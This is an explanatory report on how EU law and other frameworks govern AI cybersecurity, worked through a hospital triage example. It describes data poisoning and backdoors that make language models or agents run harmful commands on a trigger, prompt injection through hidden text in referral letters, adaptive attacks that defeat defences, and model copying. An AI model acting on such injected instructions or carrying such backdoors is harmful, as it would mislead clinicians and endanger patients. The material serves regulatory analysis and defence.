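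The route does not cover accuracy or robustness, so the maker of the hiring tool must show separately that the tool copes with faults. The AI Act's assessment procedure is normally used for both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which for a hiring tool means an internal check by the maker. Certain products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical, such as firewalls, are an exception. If the AI Act would allow an internal check for such a product, the Cyber Resilience Act's procedures apply to the security requirements instead.

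#### Could a product with poisoned training data pass?

Suppose the maker trains the hiring tool on recruitment records from a data broker. Someone at the broker has relabelled successful applicants over fifty as rejected, so the tool learns to rank older people lower. The maker encrypts its data, controls access, updates every software library and finds no known vulnerabilities. Someone who treated the essential requirements as a checklist might still approve the tool.

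Some of the law's wording makes this mistake easier. The law defines software as computer code and a component as software or hardware, so the list of components does not have to include training data. The duty to protect data against changes "not authorised by the user" fits an intruder who alters the employer's files better than it fits false records that were in the data before the product existed.

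Another difficulty is that the Cyber Resilience Act defines cybersecurity risk as potential "loss or disruption" from an incident, while the AI Act defines risk in terms of harm. *AI algorithms under scrutiny* (Beltrán, 2025), a paper from the Spanish data protection authority, treats the two definitions as consistent. Both combine likelihood with severity, but the poisoned hiring tool harms applicants without disrupting the employer, which still gets its ranking on time. A maker that looked only for disruption could rate the risk as low.

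However, the law defines a vulnerability as any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include a poisoned model. Under Recital 51, the risk assessment for a high-risk system should consider "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks" and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. Article 12 also requires the level of protection in Article 15, which lists data poisoning by name. A maker that ignored poisoning could therefore meet much of the general checklist but could not properly use the Article 12 route.

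Proving the level of protection is harder. The declaration of conformity mainly lists the product, the maker, the laws and any standards used. It does not have to include the results of a poisoning test, so an authority would have to look for them in the technical documentation, which must contain the risk assessment. Recital 51 also covers only high-risk systems, so for a shop's chatbot, protection against poisoning would depend on the general security duty and the maker's own assessment.

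#### Standards and guidance

The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the standard came out on 18 November 2026. The standard sets out general principles for managing security from design to decommissioning. More detailed standards for particular types of product will build on it, and more than 30 are in preparation. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the European telecommunications standards body ETSI put 17 of these detailed standards up for approval in August.

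The first standard can help the hiring tool's maker organise its work, but its general principles do not cover how to test for poisoned records. A published standard gives a presumption of compliance only if the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

The Commission's non-binding guidance is more useful on residual risk. According to Orrick, manufacturers must measure risks against the level of security the law requires, not their own risk tolerance or costs. If available measures cannot address a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. This supports the stricter reading of the AI Act's own rule on residual risk.

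The relationship between the two laws is less settled. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission to clarify AI Act interplay with cyber rules*, reported that the Commission would prepare guidance on this. MLex's *EU AI, cyber resilience parties compile initial list of questions* mentions overlapping security duties, definitions and conformity assessments among the open points. The general guidance of July 2026 deferred the question to a later document.

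The Cyber Resilience Act has required reports of incidents and exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (2026). That is nine days after Article 15 of the AI Act begins to apply to hiring tools.

### The hospital's duties under NIS2

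The NIS2 Directive of 2022 applies to organisations that provide important services in sectors such as energy, transport and health. It generally classes large organisations in the most critical sectors, including large hospitals, as "essential entities". Medium-sized hospitals are usually "important entities", which have the same basic security duties but lighter supervision.

A directive takes effect through national law, so the hospital's exact duties depend on its country. Their starting date does too, because many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for adopting those laws, which is given in the European Commission's *EU cybersecurity policies*.

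Article 21 of the directive requires technical, operational and organisational measures in proportion to the risk. It lists ten areas, several of which matter for triage:

- *Access control and staff security.* The hospital should close the dismissed employee's account promptly.
- *Business continuity.* Staff need a way to rank patients when the system is down, and working backups from which to restore it.
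- *Supply chain security.* The hospital must consider the weaknesses of its direct suppliers, including the triage company.
- *Testing and training.* The hospital must check whether its measures work, and staff need basic security training.

The hospital's managers must approve and oversee these measures and can be liable for failures. This partly makes up for the AI Act's light duties for deployers and for the absence of the word "organisational" from Article 15(5). The triage company cannot close accounts that the hospital controls, but NIS2 gives the hospital a legal reason to close them.

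None of the ten areas is specific to AI. A referral letter with hidden instructions can come from a genuine practice, through the normal channel, and pass every virus scan. The hospital's general duty to manage risk arguably covers such a letter, because a false ranking damages the integrity of the service. In practice, the hospital would need to ask the company how the model handles outside text. The rule on suppliers gives it a reason to ask, but refers to direct suppliers, and the publisher of the language model supplies the company rather than the hospital.

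The company may also come under NIS2. If it runs the triage software on its own servers and hospitals use it over the internet, it may count as a cloud provider. According to Recital 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 covers cloud providers of medium size or larger. Moving software to the cloud can therefore take it out of one security law and bring its provider under another, which shifts the focus from the security of a product to the security of the organisation that runs it.

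### Certificates under the Cybersecurity Act

Each certification scheme under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 specifies what evaluators test and how thoroughly. The three levels of assurance are basic, substantial and high. Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it.

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, authorities must presume that a certified high-risk system meets the Article 15 cybersecurity requirements that its certificate covers, provided the scheme's reference appears in the Official Journal. They can still rebut the presumption with evidence. Unlike the Article 12 route, this one does not exclude medical devices, so the triage company could use it.

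A suitable scheme has to exist first. The Commission adopted the first one, EUCC, in January 2024, more than four years after the Cybersecurity Act. It builds on an older international method for evaluating products such as smartcards. A EUCC certificate for a security chip in the hospital's server would be good evidence that the chip protects its keys, but it would not show whether somebody had relabelled the chest-pain records.

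New attacks on language models can appear within weeks, so a certification scheme that takes years to write may be out of date by the time it is finished. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act. According to Digital Watch's *EU Commission’s new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act*, the proposal would simplify certification and set a default of 12 months for developing a scheme. The package also includes changes to NIS2.

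### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could lead to large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 calculations.

Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, such as data centres. The provider must also carry out adversarial testing, which means attacking the model to find its weaknesses. These duties began in August 2025. They apply to the language model's provider, and the company does not take them on merely by using the model in a triage system. If the company chose a smaller model without systemic risk, Article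 55 would not apply to that model's provider either.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives more detail on what counts as adequate protection. Signing is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must show compliance with Article 55 in another way. Under the security commitment, a signatory states which attackers its measures should stop, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. It then tracks where it stores the model's parameters, encrypts them, limits access to them, and has outsiders test the defences.

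The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires providers to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without these requirements, a security team might know that too many employees can copy the parameters but lack the authority to restrict their access.

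#### Theft and manipulation

The Code's security commitment is mainly about theft and unauthorised access, while Article 15 is mainly about manipulation. Someone who steals a model's parameters can run the model on other computers, remove its safeguards and use it for purposes that the provider forbids. The provider therefore has to protect the parameter file with encryption, locked server rooms and limited access rights. Encrypting the parameters does not prevent manipulation of the triage system, because anyone who can get a letter to the model can attempt it without the file.

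A publisher might guard a model's parameters so well that they are never stolen, while the model still obeys instructions in white type in a referral letter. If a publisher instead offers the parameters for free download, theft is no longer a risk, and the Code's security commitment no longer applies to that model. The triage company still has to protect a system built on it, and attackers can study the model in white-box conditions on their own computers.

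The two problems overlap. A stolen model helps an attacker design inputs that will mislead the original, and limits on who can change a model during training also make poisoning harder. The Code covers the second connection by including checks for tampering with training data. It also calls for safeguards against misuse that withstand attempts to get around them, but mostly under safety rather than security. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast its extensive measures against misuse with the AI Act's relatively limited attention to malicious misuse. Even so, a publisher's compliance with the Code would not show that the triage system resists manipulation, because the Code addresses systemic risks, which do not include one patient jumping a queue.

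### Britain and the United States

The UK government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal and assign tasks to developers, system operators and the organisations that control the data. They resemble Article 15 more than the security commitment for general-purpose models, because they apply to ordinary AI systems and address AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

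ETSI turned the British code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. The standard is a useful list of good practice, and a hospital could require it in a contract. But following it does not create a presumption of compliance with Article 15. The separate draft from CEN-CENELEC is meant to do that, once it is finished and the Commission has cited it.

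The US standards institute NIST also relies on voluntary guidance. Its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* lists security and resilience as properties of trustworthy AI, and the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues defines the terms for attacks. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and protection against attackers who use AI.

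Some American states have gone further for the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects the parameters of unreleased models against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Both laws require developers to explain their security publicly but largely let them choose the measures. Neither would apply to the triage company unless it also trained a frontier model.

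| Law or guidance | Who is bound or addressed | What must be protected | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The system, against manipulation and data leaks | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Medical Devices Regulation | Manufacturers of medical devices | The device, including its software | Binding |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers of connected products, except medical devices and some others | The product and the remote processing it depends on | Binding; reporting since September 2026, main duties from December 2027 |
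| NIS2 Directive | Essential and important entities, such as hospitals | The networks and information systems behind their services | Binding through national law |
| Cybersecurity Act certificates | Providers that seek a certificate | Whatever the scheme covers | Voluntary unless another law requires one |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model and its physical infrastructure | Binding since August 2025 |
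| Code of Practice, security commitment | Providers that sign | Mainly the model's parameters, against theft and unauthorised access | Voluntary |
| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers, system operators and those who control data | AI systems, from design to disposal | Voluntary |
| NIST guidance | Any organisation | AI systems and the organisations that use them | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Parameters of unreleased models | Binding since January 2026 |
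| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Frontier models, under a published safety framework | Binding from January 2027 |

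## How far do current defences stop attacks?

Most of these laws require a level of protection but let the company choose the measures. Whether good measures exist depends on the attack. A few defences have a mathematical guarantee, usually a narrow one. For the others, the only evidence is how well they withstood testers' attacks.

### Data poisoning

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences against poisoning by whether they act before, during or after training. Those that act during or after training usually need access to the model's internals. A triage company that rents a language model over the internet doesn't have that access, so it depends heavily on the publisher's precautions and on its own checks of the hospital's records.

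The simplest check is to know where the data came from. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five other agencies, recommends recording each item's provenance, meaning its origin and every later change. Software computes a hash for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. People who make legitimate changes digitally sign the new version, and the log of changes accepts additions but no deletions. If somebody relabelled old chest-pain cases in the hospital's archive, the hashes would no longer match, and the company could stop the training run.

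These checks are easy to run, and nobody knows a practical way to forge a modern hash or signature. But they only reveal changes made after somebody recorded the hash. If an employee with a valid account enters false labels from the start, the signature will still be genuine. Text from the web is harder to check because there is often no trusted original to compare it with. The guidance suggests accepting such data only when many websites agree, and advises organisations that cannot check web data not to use it.

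Filtering, which removes suspicious items from the data before training, works against crude poison, such as strange strings of characters. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested eleven ways of filtering or rewriting data that contained a subtler kind of poison, short, ordinary-looking answers with a hidden bias towards a target such as the United Kingdom. None reliably removed the bias, including a language-model filter that had a full description of the attack and a method in which a model paraphrased every answer.

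The test favoured the attacker, since most of the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers and the attack's effect depended on the share of poisoned answers. A hospital with a few hundred false records in a large archive is less exposed. Audits of the finished model sometimes detected the attack, so a company that has filtered its data should also examine the model.

#### How many poisoned documents are enough?

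Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer because even 0.1 per cent of their data is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether larger models are safer. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training.

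The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. They designed these documents to teach the model a simple backdoor that made it produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every set-up three times, for 72 models in all.

To measure success, they compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the phrase on 300 test texts. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase above 50 meant visibly damaged text. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Training on more than twenty times as much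 clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest.

The result undercuts a recommendation in the agencies' guidance, published five months earlier, to add clean data to "outnumber" the poison. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained existing models further, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Training on clean data *after* the poisoned data did weaken a backdoor, but slowly.

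Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. An attacker also has to get chosen documents into the training set, which Anthropic considers the harder part. The team did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, when developers turn a raw model into a usable assistant.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that some backdoors do survive post-training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on text of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was also more dangerous, since it made the agent run a harmful command when a trigger appeared. The researchers ran the largest model 32 times on each test prompt. With one type of trigger, the attack succeeded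 at least once for 92.7 per cent of the prompts, and with another type for 10.5 per cent. Larger models were more vulnerable.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never misbehaved without the trigger. A quality check before sale would have missed the backdoor, as would the agencies' rule of thumb that an abrupt change in performance suggests an attack. But 0.1 per cent of this training text is about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the amount in the 250-document study. Some effect remained at 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in that study.

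#### A guarantee from voting

One defence against poisoning does carry a guarantee. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part, and lets the models vote on every answer. A false record sits in only one part, so it can corrupt only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, give the resulting condition:

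V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

V₁ and V₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. If the condition holds, changing any k training records cannot change the answer. Suppose the company trains 101 triage models, and 70 assign a patient to level 2 while 31 assign level 3. The lead is 39, so the condition holds for k up to 19. An attacker who falsified up to 19 records could not have changed the result. The guarantee does not cover 20 false records, and it does not establish that level 2 was medically right.

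This defence may reduce accuracy, because each model learns from only about 1 per cent of the records, and the hospital has to run 101 models for every patient. Ghitu and Wicker extended the method from single labels to generated text. They could certify some of an agent's tool choices against changes to 0.5 per cent of the data, and in practical tests the success rate of backdoor attacks fell from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent. They describe the method's slow running speed as an open problem.

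*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) deals with falsified labels, as in the chest-pain example. It obtains stronger guarantees from fewer models, but its exact calculations apply to idealised, very wide neural networks. Voting may also fail to protect the triage company if all 101 models start from the same published language model, because poison in that model can affect every vote.

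### Evasion

Suppose the triage system also reads X-rays, and somebody alters an image slightly so that the model misses a fracture. The main defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a model to make its average error small. Adversarial training tries to make the error small on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce within a set limit. Madry and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the aim as a minimum over models of the worst-case loss:

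min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is the X-ray, y the correct answer, and θ the model's parameters. The attacker adds a change δ of size at most ε. The loss L measures the model's error, and E is the average over all examples. The inner part searches for the most damaging change to each image, and the outer part searches for parameters that keep the error low even then. In practice, the training software alternates between the two, altering a batch of images to increase the error and then updating the model on those images with the correct labels. Each update requires several extra passes through the model, so training can take several times as much computation.

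The search for the worst change to an input during adversarial training is only approximate. A model can learn to resist the changes that the software found and still fail against more effective ones, so good test results don't guarantee that it will resist attacks. The results also apply only to the type and size of change tested.

Researchers often measure progress on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, which is hard for a person to see. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reported one of the best published results.

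| Training method (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, typical model | About 95% | 0% |
| Adversarial, best model of Bartoldson and colleagues | About 94% | About 74% |

The best conventional models classify almost 100 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The robust model is about six points less accurate on those images and still gets a quarter of the attacked images wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues projected that larger models and more data would raise accuracy under attack to about 90 per cent at most. Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself, because some altered images no longer clearly show the original object, and people misjudge them too.

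#### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Nolte and colleagues cite research on both sides of whether making a model robust must reduce its accuracy. Some researchers argue that certain details in an image predict the right answer well but are easy to alter. A robust model has to ignore these details, so it loses information that would have helped with ordinary images. Other researchers point out that in common image collections, images of different classes differ by more than the attacker is allowed to change. They conclude that a model can in principle be both accurate and robust, and that the loss of accuracy comes from imperfect training methods or too little data.

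The second argument is convincing for cats and lorries but less so for triage. Two patients with nearly the same pulse and blood pressure can belong in different levels, one in level 2 and the other in level 3. A model that gives them different levels must respond to some small changes in the numbers.

Any loss of accuracy from adversarial training affects every patient, while an attack affects few. If the hospital sees 40,000 emergency patients a year, a drop of one percentage point means 400 more wrong rankings a year. To be worthwhile, the training would have to prevent more harm than those mistakes cause. The average drop can also hide larger losses for some groups of patients. Adversarial training can also make it easier to infer whose records a model learned from.

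According to Nolte and colleagues, researchers typically compare a model's accuracy on ordinary and altered inputs and treat a small difference as a sign of robustness. By that measure, a model that scores 60 per cent on ordinary images and 58 per cent under attack appears more robust than one that scores 94 and 74 per cent, although it is less accurate in both cases. A provider should therefore report both accuracy figures.

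#### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does give a guarantee against evasion. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and returns the answer that the model gives most often. A small change by an attacker shifts this cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can move only by a limited amount. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winning answer stays the same for any change smaller than the certified radius:

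R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and p is the share of votes the winner is sure to get, which must be more than half. The function Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and "fracture" wins at least 90 per cent of the votes. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value. If it is below 0.64, the answer remains "fracture".

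That is a very small radius. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If an attacker changed them all equally, the certificate would cover a change of less than half of one brightness step out of 255. Changing a single value from its minimum of 0 to its maximum of 1 exceeds the radius, and so, usually, does rotating the image or covering part of it with a label. The certificate also does not protect against poisoned training data or guarantee that the model's answer is correct.

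Stronger noise allows a larger radius but hides detail, which again reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' model gave the right answer with a certified radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of the images. Certification is also slow because the model must classify many noisy copies of each image, and they used 100,000. Because the votes are a sample, each certificate carried a small chance of error, which they set at 0.1 per cent.

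This radius has no clear meaning for a doctor's letter. Removing "no" from "no chest pain" is a tiny edit, but it should change the ranking. Researchers have adapted smoothing to text by randomly deleting or replacing words, but the resulting guarantees cover only a limited number of edited words, so they offer little protection if the attacker wrote the whole letter.

### Prompt injection

#### Filters and marked text

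Some defences check or change the text that enters or leaves the model. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that tries to recognise hidden instructions in the letter and block it before the main model reads it. Other methods mark which text the model should trust, or repeat the nurse's request after the letter. These defences are cheap, and the triage company can add them to a language model that it did not build. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) recommends placing such checks both before and after the model, along with access controls and warnings to users.

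Filters also block legitimate text by mistake. One that blocks unusual text may stop a genuine letter because it was badly scanned, and that letter could be the only document that mentions a patient's drug allergy. Momcilovic and colleagues leave open whether wrongly blocking a legitimate request should count as an incident, but in an emergency department it probably should.

Published test results for these defences are often too optimistic. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attack succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. For two methods that mark or repeat trusted text, the success rate was as low as 1 per cent with a fixed list of attacks and above 95 per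 cent with adapted ones. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, which a criminal gang might have but a patient who wants to jump the queue doesn't.

#### Trained resistance

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in outside content. Several of the twelve defences relied on such training and also failed, but newer commercial models have improved quickly. The figures below, for successive versions of Anthropic's Claude, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's account of the February 2026 system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), and The Decoder's account of the system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026.

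| Model and test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, security firm Gray Swan's test | 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200; 57.1% within 200 with added safeguards |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding task | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's test | 5.5% within 15 attempts |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's test | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
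| Opus 5, web browsing | 0% across 129 scenarios |

Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly, so a patient who can submit one letter is much less dangerous than someone who can practise on a copy of the system. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, about 38 per cent of attackers would succeed within ten attempts and 99 per cent within a hundred. The actual figures are lower, which suggests that in some situations almost any number of attempts will fail, while in others a few are enough.

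How well a model resists attacks also depends on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting and failed often in another, so the triage company can't rely on a figure measured in a different one. Safeguards outside the model helped, but after 200 attempts more than half the attacks still got through.

The newest result in the table, zero successes in 129 scenarios, is impressive but compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2 per cent. That estimate assumes the scenarios resemble the attacks the system will meet. An agent that reads thousands of web pages gives attackers many chances, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1 per cent success rate for an earlier browser agent as a meaningful risk.

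Outside tests show the same pattern. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3 per cent of the time. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. The model's family and training method mattered more than its general ability, so the triage company's choice of language model is also a security decision.

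TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model rarely failed when attackers typed instructions directly, but failed more often when the instructions arrived through tools or outside content, as they would in a referral letter. Comparing developers is difficult because, as VentureBeat found when it compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, the companies use different tests and publish different details.

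#### Keeping untrusted text away from powerful actions

The most reliable approach is to design the system so that a successful injection cannot do much. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL built on this principle. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads outside documents but has no tools and cannot alter the plan. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that the rules forbid for data from that source.

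The security of this design does not depend on either model recognising an attack. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" reports that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test with its security guarantee in place, while an undefended system completed 84 per cent. Somebody also has to write the rules, and users may have to approve actions that the rules don't settle.

In triage, one model could read the letter and fill in a fixed form with diagnoses, medicines and allergies. A separate component would then rank the patient using the form and the nurse's measurements. Instructions hidden in the letter could not delete records, send data elsewhere or move other patients in the queue, but they could still make the model enter "crushing chest pain" on the form. The guarantee limits what the system can do but does not ensure that the information is true. The nurse's second look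 is still necessary because a false entry is enough for a patient to jump the queue.

### Model copying

An attacker who sends enough queries to a model can train a copy on the answers. The main defences are limiting the number of queries, revealing less in each answer, and detecting suspicious patterns of use. None of them guarantees that a useful model can't be copied, because every answer reveals something about how the model behaves.

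Limits on each account's queries slow an attacker down only if the attacker can't pose as many different customers. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three rival laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit low enough to stop them would have shut out many ordinary customers first. A triage system used by only a few hundred hospitals is easier to protect because the company can verify each customer.

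Returning less detail with each answer can help a lot. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) used the detailed scores that came with the answers to recover one layer from each of two commercial language models for less than 20 dollars. OpenAI and Google afterwards restricted access to such details. The triage company could likewise return only the urgency level, without the model's certainty, but the nurse would then lose a useful warning that a ranking is doubtful.

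Detection compares a customer's queries with normal use. *PRADA* (Juuti et al., 2019) reported a detector that caught all the copying attacks known at the time without false alarms. It looked for unnatural patterns in a series of queries, so an attacker who sends realistic cases, or spreads them over many accounts, is much harder to spot. Detection also requires the company to keep and analyse what nurses enter about their patients, which reduces the patients' privacy.

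### What can a legal duty reasonably demand?

| Defence | What it guarantees | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Anyone who checks will notice a later change to the data | Data that were false from the start |
| Voting by separately trained models | Changing k records cannot change the answer | More than k false records, or a poisoned shared model |
| Randomised smoothing | A change within the radius cannot change the answer, with a small chance of error | Larger or different changes |
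| Separating untrusted text from powerful actions | Outside text cannot trigger forbidden actions | False content in the permitted output |
| Filters, adversarial training, trained resistance, query limits and detection | Nothing; only test results are available | New or adapted attacks |

Nolte and colleagues read the word "appropriate" in Article 15 of the AI Act as an acknowledgement that complex models cannot resist every attack. Requiring AI systems to be immune to all attacks would ban nearly all of them.

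The law can still reasonably require providers to use guarantees that take little effort compared with the harm they prevent, such as hashing the training records and denying the model powers it doesn't need. A company that skipped these would struggle to show that it had followed the state of the art. A general duty to run 101 models per patient, or 100,000 noisy copies per X-ray, would be much harder to justify, because these methods need more computation and protect against only a narrow range of attacks.

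Where test results are the only evidence, the provider should at least have to attack its own system seriously and act on what it finds. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete checks. Its only check for resistance to attack is whether the provider carries out red teaming (simulated attacks by testers). A provider could pass this check even if its system failed most of the attacks, so the assessment has to consider the results as well.

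How well the defences must work depends on what a successful attack can do. Suppose 50 letters a year carry hidden instructions and 2 per cent of them work. About one patient a year would then jump the queue, and the company could argue that the blood-pressure rule and the nurse keep the remaining risk acceptable. The same 2 per cent would be far too high if the system could send patients home without a human decision, since a single successful attack might kill someone. Neither filters nor training the system to resist attacks can rule out such a success, so the company would have to remove the system's power to send patients home or not sell it for that use.

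## What does data protection law require of AI security?

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so the hospital and the triage company already have security duties, about a year before Article 15 of the AI Act takes effect. The GDPR covers personal data in any AI system, high-risk or not. It was written before most of the attacks in the previous section were widely known and mentions none of them, so authorities and courts have to work out how its general terms apply to them.

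### The four duties

The principle of "integrity and confidentiality" in Article 5(1)(f) requires personal data to be appropriately protected against unauthorised or unlawful processing and against accidental loss, destruction or damage. Under Article 5(2), the controller must also be able to demonstrate that it follows this principle ("accountability").

Article 25 requires data protection by design, which means the controller has to build in safeguards when it decides how to process the data and keep them in place afterwards. For the hospital, this matters most when it buys the system. For example, it could choose a system that takes a few fields from the doctor's letter over one that stores the whole letter. Article 25 binds only controllers, so a company that merely sells the software has no duty under it. A recital encourages such producers to take data protection into account, but the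 hospital will achieve more by writing its requirements into the contract.

Article 32 requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk". It binds controllers and also processors, which are organisations that handle personal data on a controller's behalf. The company is a processor if it runs the triage system on its own servers for the hospital. The article gives four examples of measures:

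- pseudonymisation and encryption;
- lasting confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience of the systems;
- the ability to restore access to the data quickly after an incident;
- regular tests of whether the measures work.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The article names large-scale use of health data as one such case, so the hospital needs an assessment for triage. The assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to individuals, and set out measures to address them. The hospital can't do this alone, because it doesn't know how the model behaves under attack. Article 26 of the AI Act helps a little by requiring deployers to use the provider's instructions, including any cybersecurity information, in the assessment.

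The hospital also has to update the assessment when the risk changes. If somebody publishes a phrase that makes the model reveal old records, last year's assessment is out of date even though the hospital has changed nothing.

### Article 32 beside Article 15

| | GDPR, Article 32 | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Controllers and processors | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
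| In the example | The hospital, and the company whenever it handles patient data for the hospital or for itself | The company |
| What needs protection | Personal data, with or without AI | The system, with or without personal data |
| Causes covered | Accidents and attacks together | Accidents in paragraph 4, attacks in paragraph 5 |
| Measures | Technical and organisational | Both in paragraph 4; paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions |
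| Yardstick | Risk to people's rights and freedoms, the state of the art, costs, and the nature and purpose of the processing | The circumstances and the risks, in light of the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art |

The GDPR fills some of the gaps in Article 15 of the AI Act. The organisational measures it requires clearly include closing a dismissed employee's account. Article 32 of the GDPR covers unlawful alteration of personal data by anyone, so it applies to a nurse who tampers with records whether or not the nurse is an "unauthorised third party". It also covers a printed waiting list left in a canteen.

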